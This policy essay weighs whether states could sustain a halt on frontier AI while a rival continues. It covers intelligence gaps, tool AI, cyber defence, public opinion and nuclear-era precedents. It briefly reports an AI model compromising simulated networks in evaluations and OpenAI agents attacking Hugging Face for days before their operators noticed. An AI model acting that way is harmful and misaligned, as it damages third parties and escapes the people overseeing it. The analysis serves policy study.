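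Some uncertainty would remain even if a spy copied the outsider's plans, because the project's own leaders may not know whether their next training run will produce a superintelligence. The halting states could learn when the run was due to start, how many chips it would use and which method the researchers had chosen, and still disagree about what it would produce.

### Losing the ability to judge

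The halting states would also need people who could interpret what they learned. In 1990, Western agencies overlooked an enrichment method that the United States had invented and abandoned. A country that had given up frontier AI could likewise overlook a method it had never seen, particularly several years into the halt.

At the start of a halt, researchers in the halting states would know as much as anyone about how to train a frontier model. They could judge whether an idea in a Chinese paper was new, or guess from a list of purchases what the buyer was trying to do. After five years, the rival's researchers would have trained several generations of models that nobody in the halting states had built. A stolen description of their latest method might mean little to people whose experience ended with the systems of 2026. No state has halted, so nobody has measured how quickly this knowledge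 would become outdated, but AI methods change fast enough to make the loss a serious concern.

Testing the outsider's published models would preserve some of the halting states' skill at judging AI progress, since testers don't need to train frontier models themselves. It would help less in judging secret work. The halting states might have to try a new method to find out whether it was important, and MIRI's draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training. They could permit a small, closely watched team to repeat the outsider's experiments. But the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale, so a team limited to small training runs could dismiss an important one. If the team could do large runs, the halting states would be doing frontier research again.

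The nuclear powers' experience is partly encouraging. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but it has kept its weapons laboratories and their staff, at considerable expense. Those scientists study a technology that has changed slowly since then, whereas an AI team in a halting state would have to follow one that was still advancing quickly in another country.

The people assessing a rival's progress might also benefit from reaching a particular conclusion. During the missile gap, the US Air Force wanted more missiles and gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. Former frontier researchers would be best qualified to judge a rival's progress, and many of them would get their old work back if they reported that the rival was close. A government could ask sceptics to check their conclusions, but after a few years it might struggle to find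 sceptics who understood the evidence.

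## Whether permitted tool AI can make up for a rival's general AI

States that halt would stop developing better general AI, but they could keep running their existing models, on far more chips than China has, and keep building narrow systems. If this left them about as rich and secure as a rival with better AI, they would have less reason to resume development.

### What the halting states would keep

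Tool AI means AI limited to narrow or closely directed tasks. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants the world to build this kind of AI instead of superintelligence. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he says the danger comes from systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at once. A program that bids in auctions is only autonomous, a small language model is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo is only highly capable. He would allow all three, and would also allow systems with two of the features if they were carefully managed.

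Some of the most useful scientific tools would be easy to permit. Training the protein model AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, far below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring.

The halting states would also keep their frozen general models, which can already write software and find security flaws. They could combine these models with narrow systems and ordinary programs, and have people supervise the combined system.

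### The case that tools are enough

Aguirre argues that medicine and physics already have human experts, and that giving them better tools matters more than replacing them. He admits that some cures would take longer to arrive. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that GPT-4 and the Claude models of its time could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything bigger. The models of 2026 are much stronger. However, Webb assumed that developers could keep fine-tuning the old models however they liked, and MIRI's draft would forbid large-scale post-training.

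*A Narrow Path* also expects AI to transform society without superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, predicts that most labour would still be automated at current rates. His plan favours systems whose limits developers can state in advance. For example, a model trained only to look for cancer in scans is very unlikely to hack anything.

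Eric Drexler has a more ambitious idea of what tools could do. In a 2015 technical report for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed building extremely capable learning systems that start with almost no knowledge of the world. People would then teach them a speciality and give them particular problems to solve. His later work on "comprehensive AI services" describes many specialised systems that together do what a general AI could do.

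The kind of AI tools Drexler describes might match a rival's general AI for a long time, but a state that halts frontier AI probably couldn't build them. The route he described in 2015 relies on AI that improves itself in a measured, repeatable way, and *A Narrow Path* forbids AI from improving AI.

Narrow tools may also fall behind in fields that look suited to them. Withers (2025) observes in the CNAS study *Tipping the Scales* that general models increasingly beat specialised ones, and that the best coding models are general models or descend from them. Aguirre notes that a car needs broad knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough, even though driving seems like a narrow task. In such fields, a frozen general model would limit how good the tools built on it could become.

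These are mainly arguments that people could live well without superintelligence if everyone stopped building it. A state facing an outsider also has to ask how its tools would compare with the outsider's AI.

### Nine times as many workers

Parrack argues that having more AI workers could make up for a lot. With about nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many. He thinks the country could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China everywhere else. If China spent half its compute on research and an American lab spent the same amount, he calculates that the American advantage in compute left for running AI would rise to about 17 to 1.

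Parrack assumes that the two countries' models are about equally good. In a halt, China's would keep improving. Suppose the halting states have R times as much compute for running AI, and the rival's system does q times as much useful work with each unit of compute. Then

halting states' work ÷ rival's work = R ÷ q

With R = 9, the two sides break even when q reaches 9. If China spent half its compute on research and the halting states spent none, R and the break-even point would both double to 18. Close supervision lowers the break-even point. If waiting for human approval halved the work that each of the halting states' systems did, a rival without such rules would break even at q = 4.5.

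Once the rival's model has matched the frozen one, the time to break even is ln R ÷ ln g, where g is the yearly gain in the rival's useful work per unit of compute:

| Yearly gain | Rival runs AI on all its chips (R = 9) | Rival uses half its chips for research (R = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 11 months | 15 months |

Nobody has measured this gain across the whole economy, so the rates are only illustrations. The table also assumes that the frozen models never become more useful, which is too pessimistic, because companies would learn to use them better and engineers would make them cheaper to run. If the halting states doubled their useful work per unit of compute every year while the rival tripled its own, the ninefold advantage would last 5.4 years instead of two. The rival could copy many of these improvements,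 though, which would shrink the advantage faster.

### Tasks that more copies can't do

Comparing two systems by how much useful work they do makes sense only for tasks that both can do. If a model translates documents half as fast as its rival, running twice as many copies can make up the difference, but no number of copies will solve a problem that the model has no chance of solving.

Long tasks show how a small difference in reliability can become a large difference in results. Suppose a task has 32 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt:

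| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task | Attempts needed for a 52% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 52% | 1 |
| 90% | 3.4% | About 21 |
| 80% | 0.08% | More than 900 |

With nine times the compute, the 90% model gets nine attempts and succeeds at least once 27% of the time, about half as often as the 98% model does in a single attempt. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. That is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, but much harder for nine different plans for a negotiation.

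Recent hacking tests show how quickly new models gain abilities that older ones lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos in spring 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on single tasks and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

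AISI also built a simulated company network that requires 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version was the first to solve a simulated industrial control system, also in three of ten attempts.

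At a 30% success rate, nine independent attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. Running more attempts is therefore very valuable once a model can sometimes do a task, but nearly worthless before that. States that had halted in early 2025 would, about a year later, still have had models too weak to benefit much from extra attempts. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the tests provide little evidence of how the same models would perform against a well-guarded target.

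### Whether cyber defence can keep up

The halting states would need to defend every important network, while an attacker can choose one. If they spread nine units of compute evenly over 100 networks, each network gets 0.09 units. A rival with only one unit could use it all against a single network and have about 11 times as much compute there as the defenders. Withers expects this problem to get worse because the best AI increasingly needs a lot of compute each time it runs. Defenders may be unable to run it on every network. But they can share much of their work, since fixing a flaw in a piece of software protects every network that uses it.

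Scher and colleagues argue that nobody should rely on defence. They say some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may always favour the attacker. Others may favour the defender eventually but not at first. For example, defenders might one day secure all critical infrastructure against AI hackers, but Scher and colleagues expect AI capable of the attacks to arrive first. They also think superintelligence would almost certainly lead to at least one new technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too hard to defend against.

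They make this argument in favour of a halt, but it also counts against trusting tool AI to protect a partial halt, because the halting states would be defending themselves with older AI against a rival's newer AI.

More chips can't always overcome an attacker's advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who offer to help repair software and hide new flaws in the repairs. This attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated defences catch only around 62% of the attempts. Defenders with nine times the compute would still be more than a hundredfold short of closing that cost gap.

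People who are more hopeful about defence point to contests in which AI agents attack each other's systems and defend their own. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that across 23 such contests, defending agents repaired 54.3% of the flaws, while attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When the researchers counted a defence as successful only if it kept the service running and every intruder out, there was no statistically significant difference between the sides. This is good evidence that attackers don't always win, but the contests lasted only 15 minutes, which is too short for many longer attacks.

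*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that a small model that a company could run on its own machines defended as well as a frontier model, and detected the attacker ten times faster in one complex scenario. If that held widely, older AI might be good enough for much of cyber defence. But a few test scenarios can't show whether the result would hold against an attacker whose AI is several generations ahead.

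The most promising defence is to use the frozen models to rewrite vulnerable software before the rival gets ahead. Aguirre proposes a national programme for this. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency, describes fleets of AI agents that would produce formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it behaves in certain ways. A computer can check such a proof, so a mediocre model can keep generating attempts until one passes, and having nine times the compute really helps. A correct proof also holds however clever the attacker is, so the attacker would have to look for something it doesn't cover, such as a fault in the hardware or a careless employee.

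Existing AI could start on this work. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program on its own, a job that might take a human engineer two to 17 weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes an American government competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, leaving almost two in five for an attacker to use.

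Defenders would also lose a head start they have today. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive work (Airbus Protect, 2026). In a partial halt, once the outsider had overtaken the halting states, it would own the best hacking model and have little reason to let them use it first. The halting states might have only the first year or so of the halt to secure their most important systems.

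That could be too short for reasons unrelated to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that critical industries struggle to adopt AI tools because they have no standard way to check the tools' quality. Attackers don't have to wait for such checks. The report adds that the balance between attack and defence depends partly on research funding and who gets access to models, so governments could improve their chances by preparing before a halt.

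### Weapons and intelligence

Large numbers of AI workers would help intelligence agencies translate messages, search satellite images and compare records. These jobs are easy to divide up, and the frozen models already do many of them. A rival's better AI would have more of an advantage in planning or detecting deception.

Better AI could also make cyberattacks more useful in war. Withers writes that cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because sophisticated ones take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. A rival whose AI did this work quickly could time many attacks to coincide with an invasion. Even with more defenders in total, the halting states could lose electricity or communications during that invasion.

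A new weapon or sensor could matter even more. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes research into detecting submarines ten times faster. Ten years later, the field would have made as much progress as it otherwise would in a century. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles deter an attack because enemies can't find them. If a rival learned to find them, the halting states couldn't hide them again by running more copies of an old model. They would need to have made a matching discovery, perhaps with narrow tools for designing quieter submarines.

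### Economic output and research

Permitted tools have the best chance of keeping up with a rival's general AI in the economy. Most businesses don't need the world's best AI for every task, and they can use many cheap copies of an adequate one. The rival would also pull ahead gradually. If its economy started at the same size and grew 5% a year while the halting states' grew 2%, it would be about a third larger after ten years, which would be a serious loss for the halting states but one their governments would foresee.

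More chips wouldn't guarantee more output, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to lead in applications, because it is already better at most advanced manufacturing and at building infrastructure. A factory that uses ordinary AI well may produce more than one with plenty of AI but few robots.

Under the square-root rule for research speed, nine times as many AI researchers make progress only about three times as fast. A rival whose AI did each piece of research three times as fast as the frozen models could therefore match them with a ninth as many researchers. Narrow tools would still help human scientists in fields such as protein research, where specialised AI already does very well. But a halt would prevent the states observing it from using AI to build better AI, the research most likely to widen the rival's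 lead.

### How long tools could compensate

If the rival's lead were modest, permitted tools could probably make up for it for a few years in work that divides easily among many copies. China would need perhaps seven to 14 months to match the frozen models. If its useful work per unit of compute then tripled every year, the halting states' ninefold advantage in chips would last another two years. The total would be about two and a half to just over three years. In cyber defence the time could be much shorter unless the halting states had already secured their most important systems, because a single new model can succeed where every older one failed.

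Tools wouldn't compensate for a rival's superintelligence, because it could do many tasks that no number of older models could do. Comparing amounts of compute would therefore mean little. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. If the owner lost control of it, the halting states would have to contain it with their tools, and the speaker in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* thinks that "no army can defeat it, no firewall can contain it". Both are predictions about something that nobody has built. Aguirre wants global limits to keep anyone from building superintelligence, rather than relying on tools to win such a contest.

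## Sputnik moments and domestic pressure to abandon restraint

Even if permitted tools kept a state rich and secure during a halt, its government could still face pressure at home to resume development. Voters and legislators judge a race by the events they see, so a rival's triumph can frighten them even when it changes very little. The best-known example is Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

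### Sputnik in 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a metal sphere weighing about 84 kilograms, on 4 October 1957. It did little except send out radio beeps, which amateurs around the world could pick up. The launch showed that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but not that they could hit a target, that a warhead would survive the heat of re-entry, or that Soviet factories could build such rockets in large numbers. Moscow had announced a successful test of the same rocket in August, with far less effect on the American public.

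President Dwight Eisenhower knew much more than the public did. The United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, and U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory for more than a year. Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, told him that the US Army could have launched a satellite many months earlier. Quarles also thought that the Soviets, by sending a satellite over other countries without permission, had made it easier for American spy satellites to do the same. On 9 October Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". But the U-2 flights were secret, so he couldn't show the public the photographs.

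Newspapers and Eisenhower's opponents were much more alarmed. The physicist Edward Teller called the launch a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor. In November, a second Soviet satellite, about six times as heavy, carried a dog into orbit. In December, the rocket for the first American attempt blew up on its launch pad in front of television cameras. By then Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, had opened hearings. An aide had advised him that the issue, if handled well, could ruin the Republicans and make him president.

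Within a year of Sputnik, Eisenhower and Congress had created NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and had passed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion into science, mathematics and language teaching. Congress also more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget. A panel of advisers wanted far more, some $44 billion over five years for missiles and fallout shelters, but Eisenhower turned most of it down. Even he, a former general whom voters trusted on defence, could only limit the response. The Democrats went on to campaign on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

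A Sputnik moment is a visible success by a rival that changes politics more than the balance of power. In a partial halt, the obvious candidate is the first Chinese model to beat the frozen American ones, perhaps seven to 14 months after the halt began. If China released the model, anyone could test it, and the results would be in the news within days. Unlike Sputnik, the model might also be a sign that the balance of power was about to change.

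### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

Commentators have used the term "Sputnik moment" for AI at least twice. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment. The victories gave the United States no military advantage. Chinese officials were already working on an AI strategy before Ke Jie lost, so the matches probably added urgency to a policy that was coming anyway.

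The American case came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at under $6 million. Many people took this as the cost of building a frontier AI, though it excluded research and chip purchases. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier, so R1 narrowed the American lead but did not end it. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

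Very little new policy followed. Several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. Senator Josh Hawley proposed cutting most ties with China in AI, but his bill did not become law. The government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April and agreed in July to allow them again. It also proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Trump had ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development four days before the shares fell, so that order can't have been a response to DeepSeek.

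A government that has halted frontier AI may not be able to wait for the alarm to die down. In 2025 the United States was already racing, so frightened politicians had no obvious restriction to remove. During a halt, they could immediately demand that the government lift it.

### What people say about slowing down

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they are more divided on whether to pause it. In an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. When the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in September 2026, 48% wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

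Support also depends on how the question describes the policy. That month, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 25% were opposed and that 63% were in favour even among Republicans. A week or so later, a poll of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that very few wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Evidently, a temporary pause until a regulator sets rules sounds much milder to respondents than stopping completely.

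None of these surveys asks what people would want if their country had halted and China had then overtaken it. Some others ask about weaker versions of that choice. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes one by the polling firm Change Research. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian article, covers the Public First poll in five other countries as well as the United States. The table adds a Gallup survey from Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and a poll from Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*:

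| Survey | People asked | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 carefully, 2 in 10 rapidly |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go fast |
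| Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | A majority for stricter rules |
| Digi24 | Adults in Canada and the UK, September 2026 | Fall behind for the sake of safety, even if other countries gain a technological advantage | 53% would accept this |
| Digi24 | Americans who voted for Trump, September 2026 | Refuse to fall behind, even if staying ahead means taking risks | Almost half would refuse |

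These majorities mostly support rules and caution, which would reduce a country's lead much less than a halt would. People also want both safety and the lead. In Vigers and Lall's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can have both while the United States is ahead, but a halt would eventually make them choose between the two.

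In 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people the same question about AI development twice, the second time after telling them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. The threat was only a sentence in a questionnaire, so a real Chinese success, with weeks of news coverage, could easily move opinion further. Gallup also found that Americans' support for their armed forces building AI weapons depended on other countries building them first, which suggests that a rival's actions matter to people who would otherwise prefer restraint.

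On the other hand, news that China was ahead might surprise fewer Americans than expected. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36% thought China was already more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was. Many of the people who want slower development must therefore believe their country is already losing or level. *People around the world see a winner on AI* describes a Public First poll across 15 countries that fits this less well, since just over half of its American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power. Half of Pew's respondents said the two countries were level or that they weren't sure, so many opinions are probably weak and easy to change.

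### Who would press for resumption

AI companies would have the most money at stake. They spend heavily in the expectation of better models, and investors have bought their shares for the same reason. Chipmakers would lose orders for training hardware. After the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played down the dangers and opposed new rules, according to Digi24. The AI companies might not all want the halt lifted, however. A company whose frozen model was the best on the market would save the cost of training another, and domestic rivals couldn't overtake it. Its view would probably change once foreign customers began switching to better Chinese models.

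The armed forces would want AI at least as good as an enemy's and would have secret assessments to support their request. The opposition would have the same opportunity Johnson had in 1957 to accuse the government of weakness without having to prove that the rival was ahead. Part of the press would help by publicizing figures that make easy headlines but give little evidence of who is closest to superintelligence. For example, Leavy, attacking Amodei's plan, pointed out that people had downloaded China's open Qwen models three billion times in six months.

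These groups don't always win. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) write in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that most observers had seen the ban as a victory for AI firms, but that 17 Republican governors opposed it. But the senators were defending the right of states to make rules, and no rival was about to overtake the United States because of their vote.

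Resistance to resuming frontier AI development would come from safety researchers, people worried about their jobs, and communities that don't want data centres. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called protecting workers a very or extremely important task for the government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area, including the 31% of Americans who strongly opposed it. Many people share these concerns, but a halt would give most of them only part of what they want. Existing data centres would still use electricity and water. Existing models would still replace workers, and a truck driver who lost his job to a permitted system might not care whether anyone was training a better one.

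Party politics could decide whether a halt lasts before general opinion does. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead in AI, as did 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30. According to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries in May 2026, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. If one party negotiated a halt, the other could easily campaign against it at the next election.

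### Accidents that strengthen restraint

Some shocks instead increase pressure for restraint, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, head of technology at a security company, told TechRadar that the agents had operated for days and that Hugging Face noticed before the people in charge of the agents did. In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI might soon kill everyone. The heads of the leading companies then backed slower development.

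Politicians reacted quickly, though mostly outside the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill that Data for Progress tested. California Governor Gavin Newsom brought forward new oversight standards and asked state agencies to consider a compulsory off switch for the most advanced models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen joined the calls for a pause.

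The accidents seem to have changed what leaders were willing to say more than what the public believed. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. AP-NORC put the figure at 64% in October. The two polls came from different pollsters, so they don't show that concern fell, but they show no sign of a large rise either. In the May Fox News poll, 77% of voters already considered AI regulation very or extremely urgent. The public was ready for restraint before the accidents gave company heads and legislators a reason to propose it.

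Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that fear of AI would fade. He called it an ordinary technology panic among people who had heard frightening stories but seldom used AI. If he is right, support for a halt could weaken during the halt itself, because people would have years to get used to models that had stopped changing.

### Which kind of shock is likelier to prevail

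Accidents would probably influence domestic opinion more than a rival's successes at first, since a government is most likely to agree to a halt soon after a bad accident. Over several years, the rival's successes seem likely to have more influence, mainly because there would be more of them. The halting state would no longer be training new models that might escape from their tests, while the rival could release a better model every few months.

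Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival success lowers support for the halt by eight points, each accident raises it by eight, and half of either effect fades every six months. If the rival has a success every six months, the losses eventually add up to 16 points just after each success and eight points just before the next. If accidents happen only once every two years, almost all of one accident's effect has faded by the next. Support that began at 60% would then fall to about 44% after any rival success that came long after the last accident. It would return to about 60% only if an accident happened just before the rival's next success.

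An accident involving the outsider's own AI would be harder to interpret. If Chinese AI agents broke into American hospitals' computer systems, supporters of the halt would say this was why nobody should build such agents, while opponents would say the hospitals needed better AI to protect them. After Sputnik, companies, universities and military services that stood to gain from new spending supported the argument for better American technology, and groups with similar interests would do the same here.

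An AI disaster that killed many people could outweigh a long series of Chinese successes. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations by 2022, although France kept most of its running. But French reactors didn't threaten Germany's security, so Germans had no reason to fear falling behind.

### Preparing the public

Eisenhower tried to reassure people after Sputnik, using evidence he couldn't show them. A government that halts frontier AI could do better by warning people in advance. On the day the halt began, it could say that Chinese models would probably match its country's frozen ones within about seven to 14 months, and explain why this wouldn't mean that superintelligence was close. If China caught up in month ten, the forecast would have been right, and people would be more likely to believe the next one. The government could also let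 independent experts publish regular comparisons of the two countries' models, and brief opposition leaders on the secret evidence so that fewer of them could honestly say they were shocked.

Preparing the public for a rival's successes has limits. A government that always says there is no cause for alarm will lose people's trust the first time it is wrong, and it would have a strong motive to say this whether or not it was true. Voters might also hear the forecast as an admission that their leaders planned to fall behind. Preparation is most useful for successes that everyone can see coming, such as a Chinese model that scores a little higher than the frozen ones on familiar tests. It would do little if the outsider's AI suddenly did something important that no frozen model could do at any price, and a government probably shouldn't try to calm the public about such an advance before finding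 out what it meant.

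## Past cases in which a state held back and its rival did not

Polls since 2010 have found that most South Koreans want their country to have nuclear weapons, but no South Korean government has built any. Domestic pressure doesn't always end restraint, even when a hostile neighbour is testing bombs. The United States has held back from weapons in two comparable cases, but kept to it in only one. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 and resumed in 1961, two weeks after the Soviet Union did. It gave up biological weapons in 1969 and has not returned to them, although the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme.

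### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Radioactive fallout made the tests unpopular around the world. On 22 August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated a permanent ban. All three hurried through a last round of tests and had stopped by early November. No treaty required them to stop, and no inspectors checked that they had. After the first year, Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. In January 1960, Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union wouldn't test unless Western countries did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

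France had never joined the moratorium. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and its fourth on 25 April 1961. According to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the Americans and the British in March 1961 of prolonging the talks so that their ally France could finish its tests. After the April test, he warned that more French tests might compel the Soviet Union to resume its own. On 30 August Moscow announced that it would resume testing and gave the French tests as one of its reasons.

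French nuclear tests were probably more of an excuse than a cause for the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961. American officials thought that November that the Soviet Union had been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on new designs since 1958, according to a record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. In July Khrushchev had told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the crisis over Berlin strengthened their case. The Soviet negotiator Tsarapkin later said that the Soviet Union tested because the United States was ahead in weapons development and it could not let the Americans keep that advantage, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A moratorium that preserved an American lead suited Washington better than Moscow. If China joined a halt in AI while it was still behind,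 it would have the same complaint, and an American ally that stayed outside the halt would make that complaint easier to justify.

The Soviet Union exploded 45 bombs in the 65 days from 1 September, including the largest ever. American intelligence had not given Kennedy clear warning. Early that August, while the Soviet Union was preparing to test openly, a panel of scientists led by Wolfgang Panofsky told him that the Soviets could have been testing in secret, that there was no evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to resume testing.

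The United States had prepared much less. After 1958 it dismantled most of its test equipment in Nevada and the Pacific. From May 1961, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission quietly restored some of what they would need to test underground. They kept miners at work in Nevada and charged the cost to a research programme on detecting underground explosions. General Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the commission, worried that news of the preparations would suggest that the United States was negotiating in bad faith. The Los Alamos laboratory had five devices ready to test. But the military task force that had run the Pacific tests disbanded on 30 June, two months before the Soviet Union resumed testing.

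How fast the United States could reply depended on what it had kept ready:

| Event | Date | Days since the first new Soviet test |
|---|---|---|
| First new Soviet test | 1 September 1961 | 0 |
| Kennedy orders underground tests | 5 September 1961 | 4 |
| First American underground test | 15 September 1961 | 14 |
| Soviet series ends | Early November 1961 | About 65 |
| First American atmospheric test | 25 April 1962 | 236 |

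The American atmospheric tests began almost six months after the Soviet series ended, even though officials rushed to assemble 12,000 men, 100 planes and 40 ships. William Ogle, the scientific director, told a reporter that such an operation normally took two years to set up. If the Soviet tests had produced a decisive weapon, the American response would have come too late.

The United States ended its restraint on nuclear testing mainly for political reasons, while the military case was still in dispute. It had a large nuclear arsenal throughout. When the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, the White House (1961) called this "atomic blackmail" in a statement on 31 August, but expressed confidence in the size of the American stockpile. Five days later Kennedy ordered underground tests, saying that the country had "no other choice". A report by a panel under the physicist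 Hans Bethe then indicated that the Soviet Union was catching up, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. Even so, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that the country would be safe without atmospheric tests for the time being. Another adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, warned that holding back could make the United States look weak. A Gallup poll in July, before the Soviet announcement, had already found more than two to one in favour of resuming tests.

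This left Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, worried above all that a test ban wouldn't stop the Soviet Union from preparing another series of tests. A state that had agreed not to train frontier models could likewise design one, gather the data and assign the staff before breaking any rule on training.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither superpower resumed atmospheric tests in response. This is a good precedent for restraint that lasts while others carry on. However, the superpowers could still improve their weapons through underground tests, and France and China were far behind them, so the case resembles pacing more than a halt.

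The United States also committed to staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. In the foreword to Ogle's history, John Foster wrote that underground testing maintained only a small fraction of the capability needed to do so. Foster had been one of the strongest supporters of resuming tests in 1961, so he had reason to stress the drawbacks of stopping. But the 236 days the United States took to resume atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962 support his claim.

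### Biological weapons after 1969

*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) reports that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. On 25 November 1969, Nixon ended the American programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, and allowed research only for defence. He also backed the aims of a British draft treaty against biological warfare, though he wanted to clarify its safeguards (Nixon, 1969). The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, did not provide for routine inspections.

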